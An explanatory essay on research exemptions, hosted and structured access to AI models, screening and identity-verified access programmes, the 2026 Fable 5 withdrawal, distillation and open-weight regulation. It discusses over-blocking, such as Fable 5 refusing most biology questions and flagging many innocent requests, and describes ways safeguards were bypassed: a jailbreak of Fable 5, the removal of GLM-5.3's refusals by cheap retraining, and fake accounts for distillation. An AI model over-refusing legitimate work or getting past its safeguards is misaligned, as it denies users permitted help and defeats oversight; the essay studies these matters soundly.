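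The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) nevertheless discusses training, although Szpunar warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional. He treats training as involving copies of protected works and favours applying the general mining exception to those copies. The court does not have to follow him and might not rule on the question.

If the court agrees, a company could train on any lawfully accessible work unless its owner had opted out. The company would then have little need for a research group to collect ordinary web pictures on its behalf. Research status would still matter for opted-out works, whose owners have objected most clearly.

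### What American ethics boards leave out

University researchers in the United States usually need approval from an institutional review board before they study people. Under federal rules, the board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. The rules bar the board from considering long-range effects, such as effects on public policy, only when it assesses the risks.

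This limits what the board may consider, whereas the copyright exception removes a duty to ask permission, but the results can be similar. In the hearing-laboratory example, the board could consider whether a leaked recording might embarrass a volunteer, but it should not treat a later fraud against the company director as a risk of the study. The case is harder if someone clones a volunteer's own voice, because publishing the recordings was part of the study but someone else used them to clone the voice.

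Under this rule, a board can count the importance of future knowledge in a study's favour but not the harm from using that knowledge against it. The restriction is still useful, because without it a board could block a study of policing or school discipline because its members feared the political consequences of the findings.

Many datasets never reach an ethics review board. The rules mainly cover federally funded research, and they exempt studies that only reuse identifiable information that is already public. A university researcher who collects photos of faces from the web may therefore not need a full review. If a company later turns the results into a product, these rules do not require the board to review the work again.

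### What the AI Act excludes

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has two research exclusions. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Commercial developers can also use this second exclusion.

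If research leads to a product that the Act regulates, the developer must comply once the product goes on the market or into service. A company can therefore experiment with a voice-cloning program in its laboratory without meeting the Act's duties, but it must meet them when it starts selling the program in Europe.

| Exemption | What research avoids | What happens when a company uses the result |
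|---|---|---|
| EU copyright, Article 3 | Asking owners for permission, even if they opted out | The company needs its own exception or permission to copy the works, but may not need either to use a model that contains no copies |
| US human-subjects rules | Review of the long-range effects of applying the knowledge | These rules require no new review |
| EU AI Act | The Act's duties | Duties can begin when the product goes on the market or into service |

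The AI Act handles a change of purpose best of the three, but judging a model later does not fix every earlier problem. Suppose a university posts a model free of charge and a company builds it into a product. The Act defines supplying a product on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if it is free, so the university may never have been covered. The company may now have to explain how the model works or what data went into it, which only the university knows. If the researchers never kept the relevant records, the company may be unable to answer even when the Act requires it to.

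### When companies do the research themselves

The gap would also grow if more commercial work counted as research. European privacy law normally bars an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. Scientific research generally counts as compatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to that law, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. To qualify, research would have to add to knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to benefit society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. The definition would also allow research to further a commercial interest.

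Privacy law already treats some privately funded work as research, so this is a smaller change than it might seem. Still, it would help companies claim research status for work they hope to sell. For instance, a company that recorded customers' voices to run an app might reuse the recordings to study speech recognition. Selling the resulting program would be a different purpose, and the company would have to justify any further use of the recordings for it. If the program no longer needed the recordings, there might be little further use to judge.

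The proposal concerns personal data, so it would not change who counts as a research organisation under the copyright directive. A for-profit company still could not use Article 3 merely by calling its work research.

### The case for exemptions

Asking every owner for permission would make some research impossible. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 49,000 years to find and write to the owners of the pictures in LAION-5B, even at one minute per picture. Many owners would never reply. A historian searching millions of newspaper pages or a doctor looking for side effects in medical papers would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

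*Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2015) found that data mining made up a smaller share of academic research in countries where scholars needed the express consent of rights holders. The comparison cannot prove that copyright caused the difference, because countries also differ in funding and skills. But it supports the claim that much of this work would shrink without exemptions.

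Removing research exemptions could also strengthen the companies that Baio criticised, because large developers can buy licences that universities often cannot. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, gives a related warning in its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* in the Google case. It says a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences in which foreign multinationals offer AI as a service, without solving the problems of creators' consent or fair revenue sharing.

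Independent scrutiny depends partly on open research data too, as the discovery of suspected abuse images through LAION-5B showed.

All this is a strong argument for letting researchers collect and analyse data, but a much weaker one for letting a company sell the resulting product on the same terms. Defenders of open research rightly reply that companies have turned public research into useful medicines, software and many other products, but those companies still had to meet duties of their own. A drug developer can use a university's discovery, for example, but must test the drug before selling it.

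### Repairing the gap

Some proposals would pay creators without trying to control each use. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Urheberrecht* (Ostendorff, 2025) proposes new German rules for open training datasets, including compensation. According to *Fortbildung 2025* (Hahn, 2025), a lecture for copyright lawyers, a draft report in the European Parliament considered a collective payment system and a register of opt-outs.

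Collective payment avoids the need to trace each picture through a model, but the sums could be tiny. If developers paid €100 million a year and every picture in LAION-5B received an equal share, each would earn about 1.7 cents. Payment also doesn't help photographers who didn't want their work used in AI training, or people harmed by a stranger using the finished model. A register would help those photographers by giving developers one place to check, although owners would have to know about it and keep their entries up to date.

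Lawmakers could instead tighten the rule on company influence, for example by treating large gifts of computing power as a sign of control. This would discourage companies from sponsoring research mainly to obtain its results. It would not affect a company that had no connection with the researchers and downloaded what they published. Universities might also lose computing power they need.

Researchers could restrict their results to non-commercial use, but people often drop the restriction when they pass work on, as they did with MS-Celeb-1M. The restriction could also exclude a small company making hearing aids without stopping government surveillance.

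Judging a dataset again when its purpose changes would address the gap more directly. Before using a research dataset in a product, a company would have to show that it had its own permission or exception. European copyright law already requires something close to this for lists of links, because the company has to copy the works again. The dataset's makers could help by recording opt-outs, even though they were entitled to ignore them. LAION's table already lists each picture's address and description, so it could record opt-outs in one more column. The company would still need to check again, because more owners may have opted out since then.

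This would be much harder with published weights. If the university in the earlier example trained a model on all 10,000 photographs, a company could not simply remove from the weights the 3,000 whose owners had opted out. It would need permission from those owners, or a new model trained on the other 7,000. If the university had published no record of its training data, the company might not know that the model had been trained on those 3,000 photographs.

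Someone would also have to decide when the purpose had changed. Selling access to a model is an easy case. It is less clear whether the purpose has changed when a hospital charges patients for a scan analysed with a research model, or when a professor starts a company but continues publishing. If every such use required approval from a new committee, small organisations would suffer most because they have the fewest lawyers. Letting a company make the first assessment itself and keep it on file for a regulator would be quicker, but would rely on the company's honesty.

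The university could avoid much of this by planning for later use before training. It could keep a model trained on all 10,000 photographs for its own research and publish another trained only on the 7,000 whose owners had not opted out. Training both might double the cost, which would be reasonable for a small model but a serious burden for one the size of Stable Diffusion. Other researchers who needed the complete model could query it on the university's servers.

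## Hosted access, where each request can be judged

A university that answers other researchers' queries on its own servers is using a simple form of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) develops this idea into a general way of releasing AI systems that could do harm. The owner puts a controlled interface between the model and its users to prevent harmful uses and to stop users from getting around the interface's limits by altering or rebuilding the model.

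### Lending the tool and keeping the file

A model's weights are information, stored in a file that people can inspect, copy and share. They are also a tool, because a computer running them can write an essay or sort messages by subject. Publishing the weights gives away both. A host runs the model and returns only the results, so users get the tool without the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. An owner can also share results without an online service. In 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran its AlphaFold 2 model on coronavirus proteins and gave biologists the predicted structures.

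Shevlane calls the limits on what people may do with a model "use controls". For example, a developer could stop people from using a language model for medical diagnosis by asking users about their plans and turning away those who want diagnoses, rather than removing medical text from the training data for everyone. Google's image-analysis service used both a technical limit and a check on users. Its face recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities, and Google restricted who could use it.

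Controls on modification and reproduction stop people from removing the use controls, for example by retraining a model so that it no longer refuses requests. Researchers have tried to prevent this in downloaded copies. One method makes a model so sensitive to changes in its weights that retraining ruins it, and another encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane considers this difficult because the software runs on the user's own computer. Such protection may still be necessary for a self-driving car, which cannot rely on an internet connection.

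A host can allow some modification and analysis of a model without releasing its weights. A user could send training examples for the host to check and apply, and a researcher could send a program that analyses the model's internal workings and get back the results. Hosted access can therefore support some of the work that now requires open weights, but only if the host builds the service and agrees to the particular request.

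### Why publishing part of a model is imprecise

An owner who doesn't want to run servers might publish only part of a model, but partial disclosure works badly for knowledge of how to do something. People need a certain amount of knowledge to use a technology at all, and once they have it, they can use it for anything. Shevlane concludes that there is no "sweet spot" where users know enough to achieve only the good ends. Partial disclosure does work well for facts, since a hospital can report how many patients have a disease without naming them.

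Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot they released in 2019. They worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. Anyone who found a substitute online got the whole chatbot, including the offensive replies, and people who couldn't supply the code got no chatbot. This was a crude way to select users, though perhaps those willing to take that trouble were more responsible on average. Shevlane also counts the staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure, because the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

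The argument is stronger for working software than for research papers. For example, the 2025 paper on DNA screening was useful to readers who did not need to repeat the experiment, even without its restricted data.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to look for weaknesses in its appointment system. She finds a flaw and asks a hosted model to write a program that exploits it, so she can prove to the hospital that the flaw is real.

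| Step | What the host can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Link the request to an account, and perhaps to a person whose documents it has checked | Somebody may have stolen, borrowed or bought the account |
| Purpose | Compare the request with what the tester said she would do | She may have lied, and only the hospital can confirm that it hired her |
| Screening | Run a smaller AI system over the request and the answer | A test and an attack can use the same words |
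| Answer | Answer, refuse, or pass the request to a weaker model | An honest tester may get worse help |
| Logging | Keep a record and look for patterns across many requests | The record also contains the hospital's secrets |
| Suspension | Close the account, or withdraw an ability from everybody | The user keeps the answers she already has |

A host can check whether users keep to their stated purpose, which a committee that sends out copies cannot do. When OpenAI first hosted GPT-3, it considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords. It forbade others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. It was wary of open-ended chatbots, but its guidance suggested that one limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable. Shevlane points out that OpenAI could watch the instructions a mathematics chatbot sent to the model, and so could notice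 if its developer quietly made it more general.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious requests are rare, so most of the requests that even a fairly accurate screen stops are innocent. Suppose a host receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its screen catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
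| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Innocent | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, or fewer than 1 in 100. If employees spent five minutes on each flag, finding those 95 requests would take about 840 hours.

Some hosts accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its screening software to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get past the safeguards. A minor jailbreak may get past the edge of the margin without reaching anything dangerous. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it used a much larger margin than before. It sent blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them outright, so false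 alarms were less disruptive for users.

Better screening can reduce false positives and still leave most flags wrong. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. In the example, a cut of that size would leave about 4,000 innocent requests flagged, and about 98 of every 100 flags would still be wrong. Part of Anthropic's improvement came from loosening the rules to let the model search for software flaws, though not write programs that exploit them.

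The host can also judge whole accounts. Suppose the million requests came from 50,000 accounts that sent 20 each, and five of those accounts sent all the malicious ones. If false alarms were random and the host investigated every account with at least three flags, it would investigate all five attackers and about 50 innocent users. About 1 in 11 suspects would be guilty, a large improvement over judging each request separately.

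But false alarms are concentrated on certain users. Nearly everything the hospital's security tester asks resembles an attack, so she will be flagged as quickly as a criminal. Knowing who she is might distinguish her from a criminal, but counting flags cannot.

### What verified identity changes

Suppose 8,000 of the 9,999 false alarms come from security professionals. The host verifies these professionals and stops blocking their requests, but five of the malicious requests it used to catch come from people who got verified dishonestly. The screen now flags 1,999 innocent requests and 90 malicious ones, so about 4% of its flags are correct. It also misses ten malicious requests instead of five.

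The host has gained 1,600 useful answers for each additional malicious request it lets through. That may be a good exchange if the malicious requests are attempts to deface websites, but a terrible one if a single answer could help start an epidemic.

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added tiers for people who gave more evidence that they defended computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual members must pass a government ID check. Since September 1 they have also needed a hardware passkey, a physical device for logging in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members without one go back to ordinary access.

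Organisations accept further terms from OpenAI. They must describe their intended use truthfully, report any material change, and give access only to staff who need it for authorised defensive work. They may not share or sell that access to outsiders without written consent. If misuse through their accounts leads to a claim by a third party, they must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. This liability gives them a strong reason to supervise their employees, which OpenAI could not easily do from outside. OpenAI does not expect the checks to prevent every misuse.

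Anthropic runs a similar Cyber Verification Program. According to its approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), approval lifts the default block on basic security testing for one organisation's account, and teams with several accounts must apply separately for each. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards than Mythos, which Anthropic gives to vetted users. Anthropic can set different permissions for the two groups because both use the model on its servers.

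Access for biologists is narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use, and still blocks help with weapons after approval. In May 2026 it also extended access to its GPT-Rosalind model to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, according to *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Life scientists can now apply through the program to use the advanced abilities of the newest version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

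The companies describe the rules of these programmes in detail but don't report how many dishonest applicants they reject or how many approved users they later suspend. A low number of suspensions would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that approved users are honest or that the company fails to notice misuse.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received a government letter ordering it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

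The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same flaws and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. By that account, the marginal risk was very small.

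On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained new screening software that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the weights, whereas Microsoft's attempt to withdraw VibeVoice came too late. The restriction was also temporary, so if the decision was mistaken, Fable 5's users lost at most 19 days of access. The restriction could not recall information people had already obtained from the models.

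The withdrawal was also much broader than the government had asked for. A host can exclude a group only if it knows who belongs to it. The order concerned foreigners, but identity checks were too weak to single them out, so Americans lost access too. A hospital that had built its software on Fable 5 would have lost the model on a Friday evening without warning.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that one narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic says that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop leading developers from releasing new models. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome, but it also says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the decision.

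Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The rating would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily other people could find it. A shared scale could prevent overreaction and delay, though the companies drafting it would also be rating faults in their own products.

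### What honest users lose

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August reduced these interventions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker model. Legitimate work can look dangerous. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

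Users whose requests are blocked too often can switch to other models. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, said that users wanted to depend less on Anthropic's models partly because of such interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Excessive blocking can reduce safety as well as usefulness, because nobody screens the requests of users who switch to open weights on their own machines.

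Outside researchers who study the models face other obstacles. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers and found that companies might suspend researchers' accounts for testing how a model could misbehave, and that few had an adequate appeals process. The companies also chose which researchers to help, so they could favour work that suited their own priorities. Most did not clearly record changes to the hosted model or its filters, which made experiments hard to repeat.

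None of the developers shared information about usage trends, so other developers and the public could not learn from what the hosts saw.

In November 2026 OpenAI offered free ChatGPT accounts to as many as 200,000 researchers (*Broadening access to AI for scientists*). This lowers the cost of research, but it does not let researchers see the model's training data or inspect its weights.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with judging each request. The security tester has to tell the host about an unrepaired flaw in a hospital's system, and anyone who stole the host's records could exploit the flaw before the hospital fixed it. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so it could investigate jailbreaks, and said the policy had hurt it with customers. OpenAI has warned that it may restrict its more permissive security tools where it cannot see how people use them, according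 to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

Anthropic has designed an alternative in which business customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. Automated safeguards still check for misuse, but the customer normally does any human review. This protects the customer's trade secrets from the host and could still expose a rogue employee. It is a weaker safeguard if the customer's own managers are misusing the model.

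### Resold accounts and copied answers

An approved user can pass access on to someone the host would have refused. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models. OpenAI's hardware passkeys make it harder to steal an account, but a dishonest user can lend out the device or type in another person's questions. If an account is suddenly used around the clock or for a different subject, the host may notice and can then close it.

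People can also use a hosted model to build a rival that the host does not control, by training a new model on the hosted model's answers. Hosts' terms commonly forbid this, which is called distillation. Shevlane suggested limiting how many requests each user could send. A limit of 1,000 a day would probably stop one person, but somebody with 5,000 fake accounts could still collect five million answers a day. Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts.

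With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also blocked a known way to access the model's reasoning. New accounts that connect their own software to the model can no longer edit its earlier messages in a conversation while keeping the record of its thinking. Requiring identity documents from everyone would make fake accounts more expensive, but people would then have to identify themselves even for harmless requests, such as asking for a recipe.

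Distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. In July 2026 Anthropic argued that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the best American models, and called for government action against large-scale distillation. Anthropic would gain commercially from such measures, because it sells access to models that rivals want to copy. The safety concern is still reasonable, because if a rival publishes the distilled model's weights, anyone can use the copied abilities without the original host's checks, even though the host never released its own weights.

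### Who should decide

OpenAI's terms let it suspend a member of its security programme at its "sole discretion". Critics of hosted access object to giving a few companies this much power, especially when those companies also sell the service. Kembery and colleagues add that restrictions can affect some groups more than others. For instance, if a host does not allow further training, speakers of a less common language may be unable to improve a model that works badly in that language.

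Shevlane replies that publishing a model's weights lets each person use the model but does not give the public the power to set rules for how others use it. Wider access also does not necessarily make society more equal. If shops sold modern handcuffs to everyone, the police would still benefit most because the law allows them to make arrests. Similarly, an employee with a copy of a workplace surveillance program cannot require the boss to submit to it.

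This is a good answer to the claim that open release is automatically democratic, but it does not justify leaving the decisions to a company. Shevlane accepts this and suggests governments could set standards for access, much as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. Kembery and colleagues also want governments to consider how to help people who lose access.

Harrington and Vermeulen propose an independently mediated access programme for researchers, so that developers would no longer choose who scrutinises them. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks, and it might cover AI products built into those platforms. Two research and advocacy groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used it to ask Microsoft for data about public use of its Copilot assistant.

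Giving the decision to an outside body does not by itself make it fairer or more open. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, while the government's testing framework was still unfinished. OpenAI complied but said this should not become the long-term default. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

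Shevlane also proposed a central repository that would host models for many developers, where experts would decide who could use each model and for what. The hearing laboratory could place its speech model there instead of publishing the weights or running its own servers. The experts could approve engineers who test hearing aids, refuse strangers who want to clone a voice, and change the rules if fraudsters got around them. Somebody would have to pay for the computing for each use, whereas people who download published weights pay for their own.

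## What the law requires of open weights, and from whom

A central repository like the one Shevlane proposed would hold only the models that developers chose to put there. A government can compel people to comply if it can find them. With open weights, it can regulate the developer who publishes the model, anyone who modifies it, companies that host copies, or the person who uses it. A rule that binds the developer before release affects every later copy. The government can also regulate users according to their purpose, but only if somebody can identify them.

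### Lighter duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the organisation that develops a model and supplies it in the EU. This applies wherever the provider has its offices, so the rules also cover a Chinese company that lets Europeans download its weights. The Act exempts research until a model goes on the market.

The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models, because people can already learn a good deal about a model once it is published. But the weights reveal little about the training data, so the duties on copyright and training data remain.

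| Provider's duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

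To qualify for the lighter duties, the provider must publish the weights free of charge, under a license that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licenses that allow only non-commercial use or require very large companies to get separate permission. Llama 4's license therefore appears not to qualify, while Apache 2.0 does.

The relief ends if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act associates with the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider then has every duty in the table, although protecting the weights from theft serves little purpose once anyone can download them. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that reducing risks after release is also difficult, because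 the developer no longer controls the model.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw or recall a model. A provider of open weights could take down its download page, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights would still have a copy. The penalties therefore matter mostly through their effect on what a provider does before publishing.

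Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Their duties as a provider then cover only the modification. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation than that threshold. In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers edited GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so that it stopped refusing most harmful requests. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that this took about 2,200 processor-hours and cost about $4,400. Even if each processor performed 2 × 10^15 operations a second the whole time, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, less than half a percent of the threshold. The rule rightly spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, but someone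 who removes a model's safeguards will almost never become a provider under it.

### Watching instead of restricting in the United States

In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about the most capable models, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a chapter of that report, describes what the government could have done instead, which was to ban the publication of some weights, require staged release, or approve each model's license in advance. NTIA thought such limits might keep dangerous models from terrorists and hostile states, but would also slow research, push developers abroad, and achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. A size threshold could also miss known harms,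 because people were making sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models well below the government's 10-billion-parameter minimum for a dual-use foundation model.

Monitoring also burdens the government, which has to hire experts, and companies, which may have to disclose private information. If officials find in March that a model released in January is dangerous, they can only warn people about it and restrict the next model.

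President Trump's executive order of June 2026 moved the government's involvement earlier by calling for a voluntary framework that would give it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, partly because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

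Thirty days before release is the right time to test an open-weight model, because a tester who finds a danger can still ask the developer not to publish the weights. But a voluntary framework covers only the developers who join it, and a foreign company that publishes its weights online has little reason to join.

Lambert and Xu (2026) worried in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that later measures might restrict or ban open models, perhaps unintentionally. A testing rule could do this if its drafters assumed that every developer runs its model on its own servers and can fix problems after launch.

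### Export controls and published files

American export rules require a license to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. They largely exclude published unclassified software and technology, since requiring a license to send a file abroad is pointless if people there can already download it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

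In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the period before publication, when sending the weights to a foreign partner is still an ordinary transfer. Another is hosted access. The Commerce Department's June order required Anthropic to get a license before foreigners could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but lawyers have since questioned whether using a model on someone else's server is an export.

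The government can also control the chips that developers need for training. Of these measures, only this one affects foreign laboratories outside American law, and it takes effect years before anyone knows what they will publish. It restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones, because the same chips can train either.

Officials could also remove weights from the exclusion for published material, as they once did with encryption software. The encryption change led to a long fight over free speech.

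### Whether publishing weights is speech

American courts are more suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance than of penalties afterwards. A judge did stop the *Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. A rule requiring a license to publish weights would also restrict publication in advance.

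Nobody knows whether the First Amendment protects weights as speech. The nearest precedent comes from Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student in the 1990s challenged the government's licensing rules for encryption software. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled that source code was a form of expression and that the licensing scheme was unlawful. The court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

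Some commenters told NTIA that this reasoning extends to weights, because weights communicate information to a computer much as compiled code does. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has argued that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute them. Programmers read source code to learn and argue about methods, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. For a similar reason, Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers weights, since no human wrote the numbers.

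*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required censors to decide quickly and to prove their case in court if they wanted to block a film. Under similar rules for weights, the government might have 30 days to test a model and would then have to persuade a judge to block its release. If the government did nothing, the developer could publish.

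This would prevent officials from delaying a model indefinitely because they disliked the company. The main difficulty is that a hurried court might wrongly allow the release of a dangerous model, and nobody could correct the mistake. Under American free-speech law, courts prefer to judge publications after they appear, which works badly when the copies cannot be recalled.

### China's draft controls

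On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The American directive of June, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use of models that stayed on Anthropic's servers.

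The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, would presumably count as public by the time any final rule took effect. A future model might still need a license before its first release, even under the simplified procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

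Two months earlier, Webster (2026) had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. Open models win foreign users and investors for Chinese companies, and they undercut expensive American services. Webster thought the government could certainly stop companies from publishing weights, so he concluded that it had not seen the releases so far as an unacceptable risk. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change its mind.

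He considered political dissent a less likely reason. Internet users in China pass through several layers of identity checks, and platforms with large audiences monitor what they post. The government can therefore often act on users and platforms even when it does not control the model. Few other governments have such extensive surveillance, and most people in democracies would not want it.

| Rules | Whom they bind | When they apply | What they miss |
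|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | The provider, including anyone who makes a very large modification | From the time the model goes on the EU market | Copies people already have, and most modifiers |
| US testing framework | Developers who take part | Up to 30 days before release | Developers who stay out |
| US export controls | Exporters of chips or unpublished weights and, since June 2026, a host | Before a transfer or at access | Published weights |
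| China's draft export controls | The exporter | Before the model or technology goes abroad | Technology already public, and foreigners' use of hosted models |

None of these rules mainly targets the final user, who still has to obey the ordinary law on fraud, hacking and harassment.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the American debate became a public quarrel. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a much lower price, and that the Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories.

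On July 24 a group of companies published Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged the government not to restrict open models prematurely. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and the number of signatories later passed 230.

The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find and fix more faults than one company can. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them means one failure could affect many people.

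Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

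The two sides agree on more than the quarrel suggested. Both oppose a general ban and accept that nobody can withdraw published weights. Both think open models give customers more control and increase competition. They also favour targeted measures against companies that unlawfully copy closed models, although Amodei is much more worried about distillation.

The letter predicts that broad access will strengthen defence and make safeguards easier to develop, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology. Amodei wants the law to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and mentions recent industry proposals for such tests. The letter does not mention mandatory testing, but asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If only harm that has already happened counts,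 the protections would come after the weights had spread. If a dangerous result in a laboratory also counts, the letter is compatible with much of what Amodei wants.

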